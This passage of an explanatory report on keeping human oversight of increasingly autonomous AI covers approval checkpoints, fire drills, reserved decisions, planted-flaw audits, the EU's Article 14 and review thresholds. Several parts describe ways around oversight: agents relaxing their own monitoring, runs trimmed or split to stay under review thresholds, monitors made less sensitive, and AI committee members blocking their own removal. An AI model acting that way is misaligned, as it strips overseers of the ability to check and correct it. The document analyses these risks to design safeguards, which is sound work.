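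*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who receive frequent approval requests start approving them by reflex. If an agent sends 200 requests a day and each needs three minutes of review, a person needs ten hours to review them all. If only the 20 requests for actions that are hard to undo reach her, she can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in five hours.

### Working without the software

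Someone must also decide what happens when no reviewer answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause. This means the agent acts only with a reviewer's approval, rather than whenever no one objects. Pausing is safe when the work can wait, but for urgent work, such as reading an emergency scan, a hospital needs people who can take over at once.

Park and colleagues suggest "fire drills", in which people work for a time as if the AI had failed, much as soldiers train with broken equipment. In their simulation, human capability is 0.278 when the AI is unavailable 20% of the time, close to the 0.305 with 20% required practice. Planned interruptions seem to maintain skill about as well as real failures do, and a hospital can schedule them for a quiet day. A drill would also reveal practical problems that a test of individual skill would miss, such as a password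 nobody remembers or a rota with too few radiologists.

Even skilled staff can take over only a limited amount of work, as firms found when they returned to trading by hand in 2010. Suppose software reads 600 scans a day, a quarter of them urgent, and the radiologists could read 200 without it. If the software fails, they can read all 150 urgent scans and 50 others, leaving 400 a day to wait. After three days the backlog is 1,200. If the hospital can then read 300 more scans a day than arrive, it clears the backlog in four days. At 800 scans a day, the urgent ones alone would fill the radiologists' time, so the hospital should either cap the number of scans there or hire more radiologists.

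The software's speed also needs a limit, so that people can undo its mistakes. If people take three hours to notice a fault and stop the software, and can trace and undo 60 wrong bookings in a day, the software should make no more than 20 bookings an hour. *HAIF* similarly lowers an AI system's tier as soon as the team has too few people to check its work.

These limits reduce the speed and savings that made the software attractive. The spare radiologists seem to contribute nothing in a year without failures, so their positions are easy to cut from the budget. Having them read the practice scans would help by giving them regular work. At 20% of 600 scans, that is 120 a day, well within the 200 they can read.

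### When the AI is better than its supervisor

Keeping people involved can make results worse. Suppose software makes four wrong decisions in 100, and a surgeon changes ten of its decisions. If three of her changes correct errors and seven replace a right decision with a wrong one, the total rises from four errors to eight. When all errors are equally bad, her involvement helps only if more than half of her changes are corrections. That becomes harder as the software improves, because she has fewer errors to correct. Heavy supervision may also make her changes less reliable. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that frequent or rushed approval requests can lower the quality of review.

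But errors are rarely equally bad. If the surgeon's three corrections prevent needless operations, and her seven mistakes each delay treatment by a week without lasting harm, her involvement is probably worthwhile even though it doubles the number of errors. Her involvement would not be worthwhile if the choice were between two equally harmless ways of scheduling a scan.

Because people can't approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of them, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has people decide at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The agent needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable. The timing of approval matters as much as the choice of actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* regards a request made after an irreversible action as notification, not control.

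Judging each action by its risk and reversibility works well for single actions but can miss their combined effect. Handing over any one scan to an AI system is low-risk and reversible, because a radiologist can always read it again. But a hospital that judged each scan separately could hand over all of them and lose the skill to read any. It therefore needs to know how long it would take to return to reading its own scans, as well as whether it could correct any single reading.

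## What institutions can decide in advance

A hospital that knows how long its staff would need to resume reading scans can set limits before it hands any scans over to software. Its board can reserve certain decisions for people, set a minimum number of radiologists, or cap the software's role. Regulators and legislatures can do the same for a whole industry. But whoever writes such a rule doesn't yet know whether the transfer will be gradual or abrupt, and a rule that works well in one case may have no effect in the other.

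### Decisions kept for people

A reserved decision is one that an institution commits to keep in human hands, however capable AI becomes. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose which decisions they reserve. They suggest that a standard list could include approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, pausing work on safety grounds, and retiring a model. It could also include weakening the oversight of agents. This seems the most important item, because an agent that is allowed to relax its own monitoring could make any of the other decisions without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks covers which experiment to run next and what to release, but not whether to relax monitoring.

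A commitment to reserve a list of decisions for people helps most against an abrupt transfer. If release approvals were on the list, a company in a hurry would have to break the commitment or change the list before letting AI agents approve a release. Outsiders could object to either if the company had to report it, and a promise to announce changes some months ahead would give them time to object.

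The list is much less effective against gradual change. AI agents could come to prepare all the evidence, the options and the recommendation for each release while a person still signs it. The company would then be keeping its commitment even though the person signing decides very little.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known example of states reserving a decision for people, but it is a political statement with no treaty or inspections behind it. It rules out giving a machine the authority to launch, but doesn't cover the software used to detect incoming missiles. If that software is wrong and a leader has ten minutes to respond, human control may do little to prevent a mistaken launch.

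### A minimum number of people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a minimum depends on the voting rule.

Suppose a rule guarantees people five of the nine seats on the hospital committee, and four AI systems that always vote alike hold the rest. If the humans vote at random, a motion that the AI systems support still passes 97% of the time. If the hospital also required votes from three of the five humans, such motions would pass 50% of the time, as often as if the humans had voted alone.

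The second condition doesn't stop the AI systems from blocking motions. If they vote no, a motion still needs all five humans to vote yes, so it fails 97% of the time. That would include a motion to remove the AI systems from the committee. A hospital that wants to be able to reverse the arrangement should therefore decide, before AI systems hold any seats, that they can't vote on membership.

A guaranteed number of seats for humans prevents the abrupt loss of the human majority at the fifth replacement, but it does not protect against slower changes, such as humans increasingly voting as the software advises.

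### What companies could report

Reports can make slow changes visible if they measure the right things. Among other measures, Pistillo and colleagues propose testing a company's whole review system by planting flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all agent activity and counting how many get through review. Similarly, American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know, or face sanctions.

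A regulator would have to define "got through" carefully. Suppose testers plant 1,000 flaws. The AI monitors flag 900, of which human reviewers recognise 720 as real problems and dismiss 180. If the measure counts every flaw that nobody acted on, the company missed 28%. If it counts only flaws that both the monitors and the reviewers failed to notice, which is one possible reading of the proposal's wording, the company missed 10%. The lower figure leaves out the reviewers' mistakes, which the proposal is meant to expose.

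Pistillo and colleagues would also apply their test of flawed proposals to reserved decisions. A manager who rejects everything would get a perfect score, so the company would also have to report how many sound proposals each manager turned down. Reserved decisions are also rare, which limits how many flawed proposals a company can plant. If it plants five in a year and its managers reject four, the result is compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The company could pool several years of results or run extra exercises, but managers may behave differently when they know that no real training run depends on their answer.

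Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that governments treat it as a warning sign when people suddenly take longer to review and fix flagged problems. A company could avoid triggering this warning by making its monitors less sensitive, since fewer flags mean a shorter queue. The planted flaws would reveal this, so the two measures are more useful together.

How often a company reports determines which kind of change its reports can reveal. Anthropic's index of AI-led work has two published readings, for February and August 2026, so readers can't tell whether the rise between them was steady or happened in a single week. More frequent figures would help reveal gradual change. To reveal abrupt change, a company would have to report particular events within days, and Pistillo and colleagues want companies to describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision.

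None of this is compulsory yet. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws largely do not require companies to disclose how much of their research they have handed over to AI systems. The main American measures stood as follows in November 2026.

| Measure | Relevance to delegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports, which could include delegation | Law since September 2025 |
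| New York's RAISE Act | Safety and security protocols, which could do the same | Signed in December 2025 |
| California's SB 813 | Independent organisations to verify AI safety | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | National safety frameworks; emergency powers for the Secretary of Commerce | House bill, introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency powers for the Secretary of Homeland Security | House bill, introduced in July 2026 |
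| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary, September 2026 |

Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force to quickly write a reporting standard. Companies could then report confidentially to the government, publish the figures in the reports that state laws already require, or do both. Outside assessors would check what the companies report. In the same month, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require companies to report how autonomously AI carries out their research, which resembles part of the proposal.

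### Auditing the way back

RAND has announced agency audits that would examine how AI affects human decision-making, which tests of a model's capabilities and safety do not cover. RAND was still developing the audits in June 2026. Recommendations by Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the audits might check whether a system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes, or shapes the options that reach people.

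Boudreaux expects governments, companies and researchers to use the audits on each new model. This would be easier than auditing thousands of institutions, because there are few leading models. But one hospital's committee can give a model a vote while another hospital's committee uses the same model only to answer questions. An audit of the model could show that it tends to leave options off a list. The effect on people's influence depends on whether committee members can add options themselves, which an auditor can find out only at the hospital.

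Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they still have the expertise, institutional knowledge and working procedures needed to restore human decision-making. This may be the most useful audit for a gradual shift, because the last chance to reverse it can pass well before anything looks wrong.

Suppose a hospital needs 40 radiologists to work without its software. It has 46, loses two a year without replacing them, and needs five years to train a new one. Its staff will not fall below 40 until the fourth year, but by the time trainees who start today qualify, only 36 of the present staff will remain. To avoid a gap, the hospital had to start training two years ago, when it had 50 radiologists. An auditor who checked only whether the hospital could currently manage without the software would have passed it both then and now.

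An audit every year or two can't catch an abrupt change while it is happening. It can still make the change less harmful, since a hospital that has kept 40 radiologists can recover from a sudden switch to AI as well as from a slow one.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as recruitment and education. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

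The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a wrong match could lead to someone being detained.

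Article 14 guarantees that the surgeon using the bulging-aorta software can reject its recommendations, but not that she will. A vendor could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and she could still accept every recommendation unread. The law requires that she be able to remain aware of the bias, but people in the puzzle experiment followed about four-fifths of the wrong advice they looked up, and a warning may not lower that share much.

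Checking compliance is hard for the same reason. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that the stop button works by pressing it, but would need something like planted errors to find out whether the surgeon would press it. The paper adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in some AI-driven decisions, but in less specific terms, so inspectors there have even less to test against.

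Article 14 protects people's ability to intervene in each case, which makes a sudden, complete loss of control less likely. It doesn't limit how many cases the software may decide or require anyone to preserve the skills of the people who oversee the software. A hospital could comply for fifteen years while its surgeons forgot how to read a scan. AI companies' own research isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't apply to the decisions that Pistillo and colleagues worry about most.

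### The new dates

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. Article 14, whose wording did not change, now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would normally include the aorta software. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that complying without them would have cost much more than expected.

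Two further provisions affect how much the article will achieve. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit some of the Act's requirements there, including those on oversight. Under a grace period, a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly.

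The grace period could cause a small rush, as vendors have a reason to get systems onto the market just before the deadline. Afterwards, they have a reason not to improve those systems, since substantial changes would end the exemption. In 2030, a private clinic could buy a 2028 system that is exempt from Article 14 and two years out of date. The effect is likely to be strongest for products that change little, because vendors that make substantial updates every few months would lose the exemption quickly.

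### Approval at checkpoints

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to set checkpoints at which an AI agent must wait for a person's approval, particularly before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, such as deleting data or making a payment.

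A checkpoint makes an agent wait if nobody responds, whereas an agent with only a stop button carries on. Article 14 allows either arrangement as long as people can oversee the system effectively, so a hospital could comply while letting software book operations unless someone vetoes them. A hospital that followed Singapore's advice would probably put a checkpoint before the booking, but no law would require this.

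Checkpoints work well when an agent's abilities rise abruptly, because even if next month's model can plan an entire course of treatment, it still has to wait for review at the same points. They work less well when the number of requests rises gradually, because a reviewer who sees ten a day now may see 200 a day next year. The framework also advises organisations to check that human oversight remains effective, which addresses this problem, but again only as advice.

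### Categories or dimensions

All of these rules place systems in categories, and a system can change without leaving its category. Advisory software is still classed as advisory even if doctors have stopped disagreeing with it. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes measuring systems continuously on three dimensions instead: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how independently the system runs) and accountability (who answers for the result). Duties would then depend on where a system stands on these dimensions and which way it is moving.

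Bank lending works somewhat like this. A bank scores borrowers on a fixed, continuous scale and raises or lowers the score it requires as the economy changes. Engin and Hand would keep categories such as the AI Act's risk tiers as a baseline and use the dimensions to adjust oversight within each tier.

They also name some points at which the kind of oversight should change. One is when people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples. A hospital might reach this point when its software reads more scans a day than its radiologists can look at. The hospital should then start drawing random samples, because radiologists who check whatever they have time for will tend to check the easy scans.

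Rating an AI system on several dimensions, such as autonomy and authority, can help institutions notice changes that a single score for "automation" could hide. For example, fraud software that runs without supervision but only flags payments for a person to examine may need little oversight. If the bank lets the same software decline payments, its autonomy stays the same but its authority increases sharply, and it needs more safeguards.

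The proposal suits gradual change because it tracks drift that fixed categories don't capture, but it is a framework with no tested measures. Engin and Hand suggest building an authority score from components such as who has final approval and how often people override the system. The override rate is ambiguous, as in the example of the careful and inattentive surgeons, and combining it with other numbers doesn't remove the ambiguity. They reply that governments already base decisions on constructed measures such as GDP, and that credit scoring grew from early proposals into a sophisticated working system. This is a reasonable argument for starting to measure, but it doesn't yet justify attaching legal duties to the score.

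### Staying just under the line

People can see from a published threshold where the duties begin, and therefore how to avoid them. Suppose an AI company requires human approval for any training run that costs $10 million or more, and the review takes 100 hours. Trimming a run from $10.1 million to $9.9 million saves all 100 hours. Agents that are rewarded for speed might discover this without intending to escape control.

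The company could replace the sharp threshold with a chance of review that rises steadily from zero at $5 million to certainty at $15 million. The same trimming would then save only two hours on average. Splitting a $15 million run into three runs of $5 million would still avoid review completely, so the company would also have to add up the costs of runs that build on the same model. The list that Pistillo and colleagues suggest helps with this because it includes the decision to develop a particular version of a model further.

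A trigger also has to leave time to respond. Suppose a hospital never wants software to decide more than half of its cases, and the share is rising by four percentage points a month. The board meets every three months and needs two more months to carry out a decision. The share can rise by 20 points in those five months, so the trigger should be set at 30%. If the share could jump from 20% to 70% in a weekend, the board could not meet in time, and the hospital would need a limit that the booking system enforces automatically, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading in a stock whose price moves too far.

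There are no accepted signals for when self-improvement by an AI system should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. The Institute for Security and Technology is starting a project on this problem with an initial grant of $875,000.

### The case against deciding early

Decisions reserved for people become bottlenecks as agents speed up the rest of the work. If developing a model takes 300 days of work and human reviews add 30, the reviews take up 9% of the total time. If agents cut the work to 30 days, the reviews take up half, and a rival without them finishes in half the time. A company that committed to the reviews when they took up 9% of the time may not keep that commitment when they take up half.

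A law that binds every company removes that disadvantage among them, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary lists, but the disadvantage between countries remains. The nuclear statement shows that rivals can agree to reserve a decision when both fear the same accident. But both governments hope never to launch nuclear weapons, whereas companies in both countries want to approve training runs often and quickly. An agreement on training runs would probably need a way to check compliance, which the nuclear statement lacks.

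Rules can also make people feel safer than they are. If a hospital's board sees a human signature on every operation, it may ask fewer questions than if the software were obviously acting alone. The best remedy is to require the signature, test whether surgeons catch planted errors before signing, and publish the result. A hospital that reported "surgeons approved every operation and caught 40% of planted errors" would give its patients a much more accurate idea of how well they are protected.

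Some limits will turn out to be premature. In 2024 the EU set dates for its high-risk AI rules, then had to postpone the main one by 16 months because the standards and authorities weren't ready. Critics can fairly cite this as a reason not to legislate ahead of the technology. It is also a reason to prepare the institutions a law depends on first, since they caused most of the delay and waiting for better AI would not have built them.

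Engin and Hand address a related worry that companies cannot plan if thresholds keep changing. They argue that a known procedure can provide certainty, because a company would know how regulators measure its system, where the thresholds are now, and what evidence could change them. They accept that changing thresholds too often would cause confusion. A vendor that needs three years to develop a medical product may still prefer a fixed rule, even if it is a worse one.

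A limit with a review date is one compromise, but its effect depends on what happens if the review never takes place. Suppose a hospital requires surgeons to make all decisions about aortic repairs until 2030. If the rule expires unless the board renews it, a missed review could transfer those decisions to software. If the rule continues unless the board repeals it, a missed review leaves surgeons in charge, perhaps for years after the software has become better than they are.
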